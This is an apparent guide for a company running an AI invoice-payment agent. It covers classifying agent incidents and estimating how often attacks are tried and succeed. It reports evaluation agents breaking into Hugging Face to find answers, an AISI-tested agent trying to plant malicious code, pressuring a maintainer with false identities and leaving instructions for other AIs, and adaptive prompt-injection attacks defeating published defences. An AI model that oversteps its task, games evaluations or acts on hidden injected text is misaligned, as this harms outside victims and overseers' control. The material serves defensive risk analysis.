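The backdoor will probably look like a control incident at first, because the false invoice contains no hidden text and nobody at the company told the agent to approve it. The company learns that the behaviour was planned only after somebody finds the trigger. An honest supplier could also set off the backdoor by happening to use the same reference number. The action would still count as instructed, even though no attacker did anything that day, because the agencies ask whether the behaviour comes from a deliberate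 backdoor, not who set it off.

The administrator works for the operator and has a valid login, so the agent can't distinguish her orders from the company's. The answer is the same whether she counts as the operator or as an adversary. A clerk who innocently passes on a fraudster's instructions is a harder case. SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* quotes an expert who warns that insiders may be coerced or unaware that they are helping an attacker. It also reports another expert's view that AI agents working inside a company are insiders. On that view, "insider" in an incident record could mean a thief, a deceived clerk or the agent, so the record needs to specify which.

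NIST's glossary entry for *security incident* includes violations of an organisation's acceptable-use policies. The company can therefore use its security process to deal with the employee who sends threats, even though nobody broke into anything or compromised the agent, and a security team may say for that reason that the event isn't theirs.

The October definition also leaves a small gap for people who are neither operators nor adversaries. If a supplier's bookkeeper asks the agent to pay her early, and it does so against company policy, the payment is uninstructed under a literal reading, even though an outsider with no hostile aim directed it. The company would do better to record the bookkeeper's request than to argue about whether the payment was "uninstructed".

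### The Hugging Face intrusion

An AI agent had already attacked a third party unprompted when the agencies wrote their definition. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out from start to finish. The intruder accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site.

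OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor from 20 July, identified an autonomous agent as the cause. That description would also have fitted an agent working for a criminal. At that point the event looked like an external attack, and nobody outside OpenAI could have known that it was also an internal failure. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that the agents were its own.

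OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company was testing the hacking ability of several models, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. An internal research model drove most of the activity. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. The agents were supposed to work alone, but they discussed tasks with one another during the incident, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks they discussed.

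The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems mainly to look for answers. They obtained limited private data and credentials, and some copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. They also compromised a customer's application running on Modal, another cloud company. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data. The agents didn't improve their scores, because many were trying to satisfy a rule that OpenAI's version of the test did not check.

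OpenAI's mistakes contributed to the breach. It had not applied its monitoring of models' reasoning to these evaluations, and it estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. One team had noticed disallowed internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in July did not know how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that its alignment had failed as much as its security.

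The incident was an external attack on Hugging Face and an internal failure at OpenAI. Each organisation needs its own classification in its risk register, because using the other's would lead it to look for safeguards in the wrong place. Hugging Face has to consider who else might attack it in the same way, including people who deliberately direct their agents to do so. OpenAI has to consider why its agents cheated and why nobody stopped them.

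The incident also raises the question of what "instructed" means when agents influence each other. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems because its task didn't call for it. A second agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first carried on. The second agent directed the action, but it wasn't the operator and wasn't acting for an attacker. Since the October definition covers "one or more" agents, it makes sense to treat the agents as a group, and nobody outside the group had told it to attack.

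### The UK's 122 runs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar problem later that month. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a comparison of two cyber ranges, simulated networks where an agent tries to solve a security challenge. AISI tested seven models in 122 runs. It deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the filters developers use to block misuse for hacking, to measure the most the models could do.

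In 10 of the runs, agents went outside the test and took 19 actions directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Most of the 19 were part of one sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent, so they aren't 19 independent events. AISI cautions that it can't say how likely such behaviour is under other conditions.

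In the most serious case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press the maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI noticed unusual network traffic on 28 July and ended all the runs within an hour. It found no resulting harm, although a few actions had limited effects outside the test.

The operator contributed here too. Some task descriptions wrongly led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, and it had no monitoring designed to watch these tests as they ran. But AISI doesn't think the misleading descriptions fully explain the behaviour, because some agents went outside the test even when they had the instructions they needed.

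The October definition includes the word "implicit", so an agent can break a rule that nobody stated. AISI had provided the internet connection and nobody had forbidden deception, but neither fact gives an agent permission to deceive a stranger in order to solve a security puzzle.

Whether the case was a near-miss depends on whether the term means that nobody was harmed or that the agents stayed within their limits. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion piece, presents it as a valuable near-miss because safeguards held before any known harm occurred. Under the US definition, it was probably a full control incident without harm, because the agents had already broken the limits of their task. A company that reports "three near-misses" should explain which meaning it intends.

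The Mythos 5 agent also tried to leave instructions where other AI systems might read and follow them. If the invoice agent had followed such instructions, the invoice company would have suffered a prompt injection, even though no person had directed the attacker. AISI would have recorded the event as a control incident, while the invoice company would have recorded it as an attack.

### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

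Anthropic's incidents in 2026 are harder to classify. In July, Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure that its models had breached three real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* explains that a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner had left the test machines connected to the internet, although the models had been told they were in an offline simulation. A malicious software package reached a security vendor and 14 other systems. Anthropic mainly blamed its test set-up and operational failures.

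The agencies' list of control incidents includes an agent exploiting a weakness that human error introduced, so the mistake in connecting the machines doesn't by itself determine how to classify the event. What the models could have known matters more. If a model reasonably believed the target it attacked was simulated, it was doing its task, and the failure lay with the people who had connected the machines. If it had clear signs that the target was real and continued, it had also departed from its task.

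The people whose systems the model entered would see an intrusion in either case. They would have to remove the package and replace any exposed passwords before anyone could tell them what the model had believed.

### What the label leaves out

A company often has to act before it knows whether anybody meant harm. Control Global's *Why do cybersecurity organizations refuse to identify control system cyber incidents?*, written about industrial equipment, points out that a malicious incident can look unintentional. AI incidents are also hard to reproduce, partly because a system may respond differently to the same input, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. If the invoice agent pays the wrong account on Monday and the right one when the company reruns the same invoice on Tuesday, the second result does not prove that the invoice was harmless.

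The agent's explanation won't settle the question either, because it may give a fluent reason for the payment that has little to do with what caused it. Eurasia Review argues that investigators should separate what an agent did from theories about what it intended, and check its account against logs it can't alter. When AISI published its report, it still could not be certain at what point its agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

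In TechRadar, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga makes a different complaint, that the October practices neglect the victims. He estimates that about half of the incidents disclosed by four AI developers between July and October reached an outside party. None of the victims he lists was training or evaluating an agent at the time. He sells security services to such companies, but his point is sound. Under the practices, operators should notify the people affected, but those people get little help with finding an intrusion themselves.

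Late notification can also lead to lost evidence, because many organisations delete logs after 90 days. According to TechRadar, OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after one breach, and Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies. The invoice company should therefore keep its access logs for longer than 90 days, even if its own agent has never misbehaved.

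The same article criticizes the definition for leaving out hijacked agents. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants a single count of harmful actions by AI agents, since the count would omit every successful prompt injection. It matters less for choosing safeguards, because several of the agencies' practices, such as restricting an agent's network access and preparing a fast way to shut it down, would also limit what a fraudster could do with the invoice agent.

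### Why the distinction is still useful

Attacks and uninstructed actions require different investigations. After a prompt injection, the company needs to find the email that carried it, search for others like it, and warn its bank and any suppliers whose details the agent revealed. After an uninstructed split payment, it needs to check whether other agents built on the same model have done the same thing, and whether an impossible or badly written task encouraged this.

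Attacks and failures also need different remedies. Suspending a fraudster's account with a supplier portal may delay him, but it won't stop an agent from finding its own way around a limit. OpenAI is training its models to stop safely when a task is broken or impossible. That could reduce the cheating behind the Hugging Face intrusion, but it wouldn't stop a fraudster whose hidden text requests a payment that is easy to make and looks legitimate.

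If a model takes an uninstructed action during training, a careless correction might reinforce the behaviour or teach the model to hide it. Under the October practices, developers should design their recovery procedures to avoid both outcomes. A company that rents a finished model can't do this itself, but it can tell the developer what happened, which is another reason to establish whether anybody instructed the agent.

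These are good reasons to record whether an attacker was involved, but they don't justify putting every event into one of two separate categories, because OpenAI needed to fix both its agents' behaviour and its security.

### Three fields for every event

The company should record the initiating actor, the exploited weakness and the failed safeguard in separate fields:

- The initiating actor is the person, group or AI system that started the harmful sequence. "Unknown" is an acceptable entry, and so is "agent, uninstructed".
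- The exploited weakness is whatever made the harm possible. If the event was an accident, the field holds the weakness that the accident exposed.
- The failed safeguard is the measure that should have prevented or limited the harm. If there was no such measure, the entry should be "none", because adding a missing safeguard is a different job from repairing one.

| Event | Initiating actor | Exploited weakness | Failed safeguard |
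|---|---|---|---|
| **Hidden text redirects a payment** | Stranger | The agent follows instructions in invoices and can pay unconfirmed accounts. | A clerk should have confirmed the new account but skipped the call. |
| **A backdoor approves a false invoice** | Whoever planted the backdoor, perhaps unknown | The downloaded model contains hidden behaviour. | Tests before release did not include the trigger. |
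| **An administrator pays herself** | Administrator | One person can change the agent's instructions. | None |
| **An employee sends threats through the agent** | Employee | The agent can email anyone. | None |
| **The agent splits a €30,000 payment** | Agent, uninstructed | The limit applies to single payments. | The approval rule did not catch the split. |
| **Hugging Face intrusion, in OpenAI's records** | OpenAI's agents, uninstructed | The agents cheated on tasks they could not solve. | Isolation failed, and reasoning monitors were not running. |
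| **Hugging Face intrusion, in Hugging Face's records** | At first an unknown party's agents, later OpenAI's | Its own systems had security flaws. | Access controls did not keep the agents out. |

If several people or systems were involved, the company should list them in order. If a clerk forwards a fraudster's email without suspecting anything, the company should list the fraudster first and the clerk second. The record should also give the evidence for each entry and the date of any change. For more serious events, Eurasia Review suggests recording the agent's original task and tools, how the organisation detected and contained the event, its effects on others, and the conditions for restarting.

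Suppose the company discovers on a Monday that its agent has paid €19,000 to an account nobody recognises. The company doesn't yet know who initiated the event, but it already knows one weakness, which is that the agent can pay accounts nobody has confirmed. It can block such payments the same day. If an investigator finds hidden text in the invoice on Friday, she changes the initiating actor from "unknown" to "stranger" and adds to the weakness field that the agent acts on hidden text. The event remains a single entry, so nobody will later count it as both an attack and a separate failure.

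## Estimating how likely an attack is to be attempted

The company's past records are a better guide to its agent's misreadings than to attacks, because fraudsters may change their plans when the company changes its defences, while a confusing invoice layout doesn't get more confusing in response to the agent's training.

NIST uses the term "threat shifting" for the way attackers adapt to safeguards by changing their timing, target, resources or method. Suppose a fraudster learns that a clerk now telephones suppliers whose bank details have changed. He could wait until she goes on holiday, try a different company, pay for software that imitates the supplier's voice, or hide instructions to the agent in an invoice. NIST warns that such responses aren't always predictable.

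Past frequency is still useful for estimating some attacks. Many fraudsters send the same doctored invoice to thousands of companies and never learn what defences any of them has. Nothing this company does affects how many of them there are, so it can estimate the risk from past frequency, much as it would for bad weather. But a former employee who knows the clerk's holiday dates may never attempt fraud, and a count of past attempts is almost no help in predicting whether he will.

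### NIST's three steps

To estimate likelihood under SP 800-30, the assessor works in three steps:

1. Rate how likely an attacker is to start the attack within a stated period.
2. Rate how likely the attack is to do harm once he has started it.
3. Combine the two ratings into an overall likelihood.

For the first rating, NIST gives three reasons to expect no attempt. The attacker may know that the attack needs more capability than he has, he may not expect it to get him what he wants, or he may not be targeting the organisation at all. Lack of capability alone doesn't prevent an attempt, because a fraudster who wrongly believes that his hidden text will fool the agent will still send it. The company should count that as an attempt even if it has almost no chance of working.

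NIST also asks for a written reason for each rating, which can cover deterrence and threat shifting. But its scale for attempts is much vaguer than its scale for accidents:

| Level | An accident happens | An attacker is |
|---|---|---|
| **Very High** | More than 100 times a year | Almost certain to try |
| **High** | 10 to 100 times a year | Highly likely to try |
| **Moderate** | 1 to 10 times a year | Somewhat likely to try |
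| **Low** | Less than once a year but more than once in 10 years | Unlikely to try |
| **Very Low** | Less than once in 10 years | Highly unlikely to try |

NIST describes the likelihood of accidents in both words and frequencies, but describes the likelihood of attacks only in words. A manager who reads that an attack is "somewhat likely" can't tell whether to expect one attack this year or five. The company can solve this by using the accident frequencies for attacks too, so that the assessor has to give a number that can be checked against what later happens.

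In the third step, an organisation can combine the two ratings using NIST's table, or it can take the higher rating, the lower rating, only the attempt rating, only the harm rating, or a weighted average. Suppose the company rates the likelihood of an attempt High and the likelihood of harm Low. NIST's table gives Moderate, the higher rating gives High and the lower rating gives Low. Because two companies with the same evidence could report opposite results, NIST tells organisations to state their rule. It also says that these likelihoods are scores based on evidence and judgement, not statistical probabilities. If the company estimates a yearly number of attempts, it can multiply that number by the share that succeed.

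### Cox's objections to multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence

The US Department of Homeland Security has used a similar calculation to decide which infrastructure to protect against terrorists:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Here "threat" means the probability of an attack, "vulnerability" means the probability that an attack succeeds if attempted, and "consequence" means the loss from a successful attack. The first two meanings are narrower than usual. If a fraudster has a 50% chance of attacking this year, his attack has a 20% chance of working, and the loss would be €19,000, the formula gives a risk of €1,900 a year.

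In *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox (2008) objected to several assumptions behind such calculations and argued that the calculations can fail to direct money where it would reduce risk most.

Multiplying the three numbers assumes that they don't rise and fall together. Suppose an attack on the invoice agent normally has a 10% chance of success, but 60% in August, when the clerk who checks new accounts is away. The average over the year is about 14%, so the expected number of successes from two attacks is about 0.28. But if fraudsters learn from the clerk's automatic reply when she is away, and both attacks come in August, the expected number is 1.2, more than four times as high.

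Adding up the results for different attacks can also overstate the total risk. A fraudster planning a single theft might use either email or the company's supplier portal. If the company assesses each route as though he were certain to choose it, the total includes his theft twice.

Cox also objected that risk scores can't show how best to divide a budget. The largest risk may be very expensive to reduce, while a phone call might remove most of a smaller one. To choose between them, the company needs to know how much each safeguard would lower the risk and what it would cost.

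The inputs are ambiguous and subjective. In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) illustrate this with an attacker who waits until his chance of success reaches a level he has chosen. A patient attacker attacks less often than an impatient one, but each attack is more likely to succeed. The probability that an attack succeeds "if it occurs" therefore depends on what made the attacker go ahead, which the formula leaves out.

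Cox's most basic objection is to assigning probabilities directly to an intelligent opponent's actions. He thinks analysts should instead model how the opponent pursues his goals as he learns more. Brown and Cox give the example of an attacker who has seen the defender's ranking of five attacks from most to least likely. He avoids the top two because the defender may have prepared for them, and the bottom two because they may be too unlikely to work. He therefore picks the middle one, and the ranking is wrong because he read it. Another attacker might trust the defender's experts and try whichever attack they consider most likely to succeed, so even a random ranking would turn out to be correct.

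Fraudsters can see some of the invoice company's defences, although few will see its risk register. For example, a fraudster who emails the supplier portal may get a reply asking for a second form of identification.

### When the attacker knows more than the defender

Keeping the assessment secret doesn't fully solve this problem, because attackers can do their own research. In another of Brown and Cox's invented examples, a terrorist can carry out one of two attacks. Attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded against an undefended target. The defender can protect heavily against one attack, cutting its deaths to 100,000, or lightly against both, cutting the deaths from either to 200,000.

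B is the better bet for the attacker, so the obvious plan is to defend heavily against B. The expected deaths calculated from these figures show when that plan fails:

| What the attacker can find out before choosing | Defend heavily against B | Defend lightly against both |
|---|---|---|
| **Nothing useful** | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| **Whether B would succeed** | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| **Whether each attack would succeed** | 342,000 | 144,000 |

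In the middle row, the attacker learns 60% of the time that B will work, and uses it. The other 40% of the time he uses A, which the defender has no protection against. In the last row, he uses A whenever it will work and B only when A won't. He gives up 28% of the time, when he learns that both would fail, so better information can prevent an attack.

Brown and Cox recommend what they call robust decisions. The defender lists the attack probabilities that are consistent with what he knows, then chooses the defence with the least bad worst case. Here that means defending lightly against both, which doubles the expected deaths if the attacker can't find out anything useful. This approach makes sense when the defender doesn't know what the attacker can learn, but a defender with good evidence could do better by using it.

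Records of past attacks can also mislead a defender about what attackers will do next. Brown and Cox show this with another set of invented figures:

| | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| **Skilled attackers** | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| **Less skilled attackers** | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| **All attackers** | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

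B works better than A for both groups of attackers. A's overall success rate is about four times B's only because the skilled attackers mostly used A. If the defender strengthens the defences against A and the skilled attackers move to B, more of their attacks will succeed than before. The invoice company should therefore record what it can about who used each route, such as whether the sender knew the names of its staff.

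### Replies from defenders of the formula

Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, defended the use of probabilities. As Brown and Cox quote them, they consider expected losses a useful first indicator of terrorism risk. They also see no fundamental difference between using current knowledge to assign a probability to a terrorist's actions and using it to assign one to the behavior of a storm or a machine.

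In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, Brown and Cox (2011) describe and answer Ezell's reply to the criticism. Ezell complained that Brown and Cox had repackaged limitations his own paper had already identified, and argued that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox answer that analysts can't take account of facts that only the terrorists have. That is true, but an analyst can know that such facts probably exist and give a wider range of probabilities to allow for them.

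Ezell also objected that small invented examples don't prove that the alternative methods would work on real terrorism problems. Brown and Cox replied that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. They are right, and their examples show that the formula can rank defences wrongly. But the examples don't show how often this happens in practice, or whether an ordinary company could build something better.

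The two sides also disagree about expert forecasts. Brown and Cox cite research in which experts' predictions of political events and conflicts were slightly less useful than random guesses. Ezell pointed to a US crisis-warning project with a target of 80% accuracy. Brown and Cox quote an evaluation of that project that found a naive model could come close to the target by relying on what happened in the previous period. Such a model misses every new conflict. A company that predicts "no attack this year" because it had none last year might likewise be right for several years, then wrong in the year an attack comes, when a good forecast would have been most useful.

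Terrorist attacks are rare, and a small number of people decide whether to carry them out. Invoice fraud is more common, and many people who don't know one another attempt it, so an estimate of its yearly rate can be better than a guess. Cox's objections apply most strongly when the company uses that estimate to predict what will happen after it changes its defences.

The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) called threat, vulnerability and consequence a "philosophically suitable framework" for breaking risk down. It also cited Cox when warning that pitfalls in risk tools could sometimes invalidate the results. The invoice company can still use the three terms to organise its questions, but it should consider how attackers would respond to each safeguard before multiplying the terms to rank the safeguards.

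### When attackers switch routes

Suppose doctored invoices can reach the agent by email or through the supplier portal, and 50% of attacks by each route succeed. In the past, 80% of attacks came by email and 20% through the portal. The company then improves its email checks so that only 10% of attacks by email succeed.

If attackers keep using the routes in the same proportions, the overall success rate becomes:

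(0.8 × 10%) + (0.2 × 50%) = 18%

The improvement seems to have cut the rate from 50% to 18%. But if everyone who used email switches to the portal, the rate stays at 50%. If only some of them switch, it falls somewhere in between:

overall success rate = 18% + (32% × share of email attackers who switch)

If half of them switch, the rate is 34%. The company can't determine from past figures which result to expect, because attackers had no reason to prefer either route when both worked equally well. They may have used email out of habit, or because the portal requires a supplier's login and is harder to reach. Fewer of them would switch if the login was the reason.

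The number of attacks may also change. If half of the email attackers switch to the portal and the other half move on to other companies, the total falls from 10 attacks a year to six. The success rate is still 50%, but the company suffers three successful attacks instead of five. It should track the number of attempts as well as the success rate, and watch both routes for a while before counting the thefts it has prevented.

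### Games and adversarial risk analysis

Cox proposes two-level optimisation as an alternative to the formula. The defender works out the attacker's best response to each affordable defence, then chooses the defence that leaves the best result for itself.

Suppose the invoice company could spend the same money either on improving email alone or on reducing the success rate to 30% on both routes. If attackers split between the routes as they have in the past, improving email alone looks much better, because 18% of attacks would succeed instead of 30%. But the company should improve both if the attacker always chooses the easier route, because he would otherwise use the portal and succeed 50% of the time.

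This method needs less historical data than the formula, but even this simple version assumes that the attacker knows how well each route works, cares only about success, and can switch routes without effort or expense. Many game-theoretic models also assume that each side knows the other's options and goals, which is unrealistic if, for example, a fraudster doesn't know about the company's new email filter.

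David Ríos Insua, Jesús Ríos and David Banks proposed a method with weaker assumptions in *Adversarial Risk Analysis* (2009). The defender still models the attacker's decision, but treats his beliefs and goals as uncertain. For the invoice company, the method has four steps:

1. List the attacker's options, including leaving the company alone.
2. Describe the uncertainty about what he wants, what each option costs him, and how likely he thinks it is to work.
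3. Draw many possible attackers from those descriptions and work out what each would choose.
4. Use the share of attackers who choose each option as its probability.

For example, the company might judge that 70% of the email attackers would discover the new checks and switch to the portal. The overall success rate would then be about 40%. This result is only as accurate as the 70% estimate, and the usual version of the method also assumes that the attacker chooses whatever seems best to him. A team will also assign no probability to a third route if it has never thought of one.

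The company may not need a precise figure, though. Improving email alone is better only if fewer than 37.5% of the email attackers switch. If the team is confident that well over 37.5% would switch, more research into fraudsters' habits won't change its decision. Brown and Cox make the more general point that information has no value for a decision it can't change.

For a single agent, a full simulation is probably too much work. The company can get most of the benefit by writing down how attackers might respond to each proposed safeguard and calculating the result if none, half or all of the attackers respond that way.

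### Evidence for an attempt rate

NIST has a scale that rates the relevance of an attack by where the evidence comes from. Attacks that the organisation has seen itself rank highest, followed by those that its peers or partners have seen. Attacks that a trusted source has reported rank next, then those that a trusted source has only predicted, and last those that a somewhat credible source has described. The scale doesn't measure likelihood, but it gives a good order in which to look for evidence.

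The company should start with its own records, including those of failed attempts. It should look at fraud against human clerks as well as the agent, because the same people may try both. It should also estimate how many attempts it misses. For example, if it planted 10 harmless test invoices with hidden text and its monitoring noticed only five, the real number of attacks could be about twice the number it detects. It could be higher if attackers hide their text better than the testers did.

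A short period without a detected attack is weak evidence that attacks are rare. Suppose the agent has run for three months without one. If attacks came at random at an average of two a year, about 61% of three-month periods would contain none. Even at 10 a year, about 8% would contain none. The evidence is even weaker if fraudsters haven't yet learned that the agent exists.

Threat intelligence, meaning information about attackers and their methods, can come from the company's bank, other firms in its industry and security suppliers. The company should ask how many firms each report covers, because it can't estimate a rate from the number of attacks alone. Five attacks in a year among 10 similar companies would suggest a rate of 0.5 per company, while five among 10,000 would suggest 0.0005.

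The attacker's likely profit is another useful check, particularly when there are few records. A fraudster who cares only about money has a reason to try if:

chance of success × payment > cost of trying

Suppose an attacker would receive a €19,000 payment and the attack costs him €400, including the trouble of opening a bank account and the risk of arrest. The attack is worth trying if he expects to succeed more than about 2% of the time. If AI tools cut the cost to €40, about 0.2% is enough. Cheap attacks can therefore become common even when most fail. The calculation doesn't estimate how many people know about the opportunity or are willing to commit fraud.

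Recent cases suggest that AI is lowering these costs. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it called GTG-1002, had used its Claude Code tool against about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work, with people making a small number of important decisions. An earlier case is more relevant to the invoice company, because a state espionage group is unlikely to want €19,000 from it. In August 2025, Anthropic described one criminal who had used the same tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand money from them.

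These cases show that a small team can now run many attacks at once. They don't give an attempt rate for any one company, because nobody knows how many similar campaigns went unnoticed. Anthropic could see these campaigns because the attackers used its service, but it couldn't see a criminal running a downloaded model on his own computer.

### A range for the invoice agent

The company needs an estimate of how many outsiders a year will try to steal money by manipulating what the agent reads. It should count attacks by campaign, a series of attempts by one attacker against one system, so thirty emails from one fraudster count as one campaign. Dishonest employees and suppliers who pad their bills have different opportunities, so they need separate estimates.

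Suppose the company's records show six campaigns of invoice fraud by outsiders in the three years before it introduced the agent, or two a year. All of them targeted clerks. The team can build a range from that figure:

| Estimate | Campaigns a year | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| **Low** | 0.2 | Only one in 10 of these fraudsters adapts his methods to an agent. |
| **Central** | 2 | Fraudsters target the agent as often as they targeted the clerks. |
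| **High** | 10 | Cheaper AI tools lead to five times as many campaigns. |

The assumptions behind the low and high estimates are judgements, and another team might choose different ones. The range is wide because the company has good evidence about fraud against clerks but very little about fraud against payment agents. If campaigns come independently at a steady rate, the chance of at least one in a year is about 18% at the low estimate, 86% at the central one and almost 100% at the high one. Real campaigns may instead come in clusters, for instance if one fraudster succeeds and tells others.

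On NIST's frequency scale for accidents, the low estimate would be Low, the central one Moderate, and the high one on the line between Moderate and High. The company should keep all three numbers in its register, because an entry of only "Moderate" wouldn't show that the evidence also allowed for one campaign in five years.

### When to redo the estimate

NIST tells organisations to decide how long an assessment's results will remain useful and what would make them out of date. For attacks involving AI, a year is probably too long to rely on the same results. In December 2025, AISI reported that the length of cyber tasks that AI models could complete without help was doubling about every eight months. At that pace, the length nearly triples in a year, and AISI's results in 2026 have been above that trend.

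AISI also put the lag between the best closed models and open-weight models, which anyone can download, at about four to eight months. A fraudster who can't get a closed model to help him in January may therefore be able to download one of similar ability by September and remove its safeguards. The length of the cyber tasks a model can complete measures its capability, not how many people will attack. The company should still check any rating that depends on an attack being too difficult at least every six months.

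Some events should prompt the company to redo the estimate sooner:

- **An attempt on a payment agent:** if the company or a similar firm detects one, the low estimate may no longer be plausible.
- **A larger prize:** raising the €20,000 limit makes the agent more attractive to thieves.
- **A new way in:** connecting the agent to another mailbox or tool gives attackers a route that the old estimate didn't cover.
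- **A stronger defence on one route:** attackers may switch, so the company should re-estimate the number of attempts on every other route.
- **Publicity:** a blog post or a departing employee may reveal how the agent works.
- **Easier methods:** a downloadable model or ready-made attack kit may do something the team had assumed was beyond most fraudsters.

A new estimate can also be lower. If four of the six past campaigns came from one group and the police have since arrested its members, the company has good reason to lower its central estimate, at least until someone else starts using the same method.

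## Measuring how often attacks on AI systems succeed

To predict how many thefts to expect each year, the company needs estimates of both the number of campaigns and the chance that a campaign succeeds. The agent's record on ordinary invoices is a poor guide to that chance.

### Typical cases and worst cases

Suppose the company tests the agent on 1,000 invoices drawn at random from last year's 100,000, and the agent handles 999 of them correctly. This is good evidence that it rarely misreads an ordinary invoice. But if two of last year's invoices contained hidden instructions, the sample had a 98% chance of missing both. Even if the sample included them, the test would show only how the agent responds to those two texts.

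Random testing samples typical cases, but a fraudster searches for the worst one. He can try hundreds of hidden messages and keep the one that works. An agent that gets better at reading ordinary invoices may still be just as easy to fool.

Security researchers measure the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim. The rate is meaningful only for a specified attacker and number of attempts.

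### From one try to many

If every try has the same chance p of success and no try affects another, the chance that k tries all fail is (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^k

| Success rate per try | 10 tries | 50 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.1%** | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| **0.5%** | 4.9% | 22.2% | 39.4% |
| **1%** | 9.6% | 39.5% | 63.4% |
| **5%** | 40.1% | 92.3% | 99.4% |

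If each attack on an agent has a 1% chance of success, a fraudster who emails it 100 times has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once, and each extra email costs him almost nothing. A manager who hears only "1%" may wrongly think the agent is safe.

### When tries are not independent

In practice some attacks are much better than others, and attackers learn from their failures. These two facts move the answer in opposite directions.

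The formula gives too high an answer when some attacks are more likely to work than others. Suppose one fraudster in ten has a method that works 10% of the time, and the other nine have methods that never work. The average success rate is 1% per try, so the formula gives a 63.4% chance of at least one success in 100 tries. But only the fraudsters with the working method could succeed, and almost all of them would, so about 10% of fraudsters would succeed overall.

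Real tests show the same effect. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a benchmark by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security. Strong prompt injections got past Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on the first try 4.7% of the time, within 10 tries 33.6% of the time and within 100 tries 63% of the time. Given the first-try rate, the formula would predict about 38% for 10 tries, which is close, and 99% for 100, which is much too high, probably because almost no attacks worked in some of the test scenarios.

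The formula's answer is too low if p comes from first tries and the attacker learns from his failures. A fraudster who finds that the agent ignores text in an invoice's footer can move the text to the payment notes, and his tenth try may be much more likely to succeed than his first.

Repeating the same attack can also work, because a language model may respond differently to the same text each time. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to an older model, Llama 2 7B, without disguising them. They asked for 50 answers to each request, with the model's randomness turned up. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The earlier study that supplied the requests had reported a 31% success rate with one answer per request.

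### Attackers who adapt

The best evidence on how much learning helps attackers comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which tested new attacks on 12 published defences. Some defences were meant to stop prompt injection and others jailbreaks, in which users try to get a model to do something its developer forbids. Most of the original studies had reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

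The older studies had mainly used fixed lists of known attacks, or general attack programs not designed for the specific defence. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence. In one method, a language model proposed an attack, received the defended system's response, and used a score and written feedback to improve its next attempt, with up to 800 attempts per scenario. The table shows results for an agent running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in simulated office tasks.

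| Defence against prompt injection | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack | Median tries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| **Repeating the user's request after the untrusted text** | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| **A filter that looks for hidden instructions (PIGuard)** | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| **A second run that checks for suspicious actions (MELON)** | 0% | 89% | 20 |

The last column leaves out scenarios in which the adaptive attack never succeeded. A company that relied on the fixed attack would have judged the filter and the second run to be perfect.

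People did even better than the automated search. More than 500 took part in a contest with $20,000 in prizes. Together, they beat all 29 scenarios that the search also covered, while the search beat 69% of them. The most successful person who tried all 29 beat 75%. A crowd is a tougher test than a single fraudster, though fraudsters can also share methods.

The test was deliberately generous to attackers because Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether a defence could fail, not how hard it would be to defeat. When attacking a filter, the program received the filter's confidence score after each try. A fraudster who emails the invoice company may learn only whether the money arrives. But he can practise on a similar system of his own, and if it behaves like the company's, he needs far fewer than 800 tries against the company's system.

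The tests also used models from 2025 and left out the benchmark's banking tasks, which the researchers considered less realistic for agents at the time. So although the results show that tests with fixed attacks can be very misleading, they don't give a success rate for a payment agent in 2026.

### A public contest with 13 models

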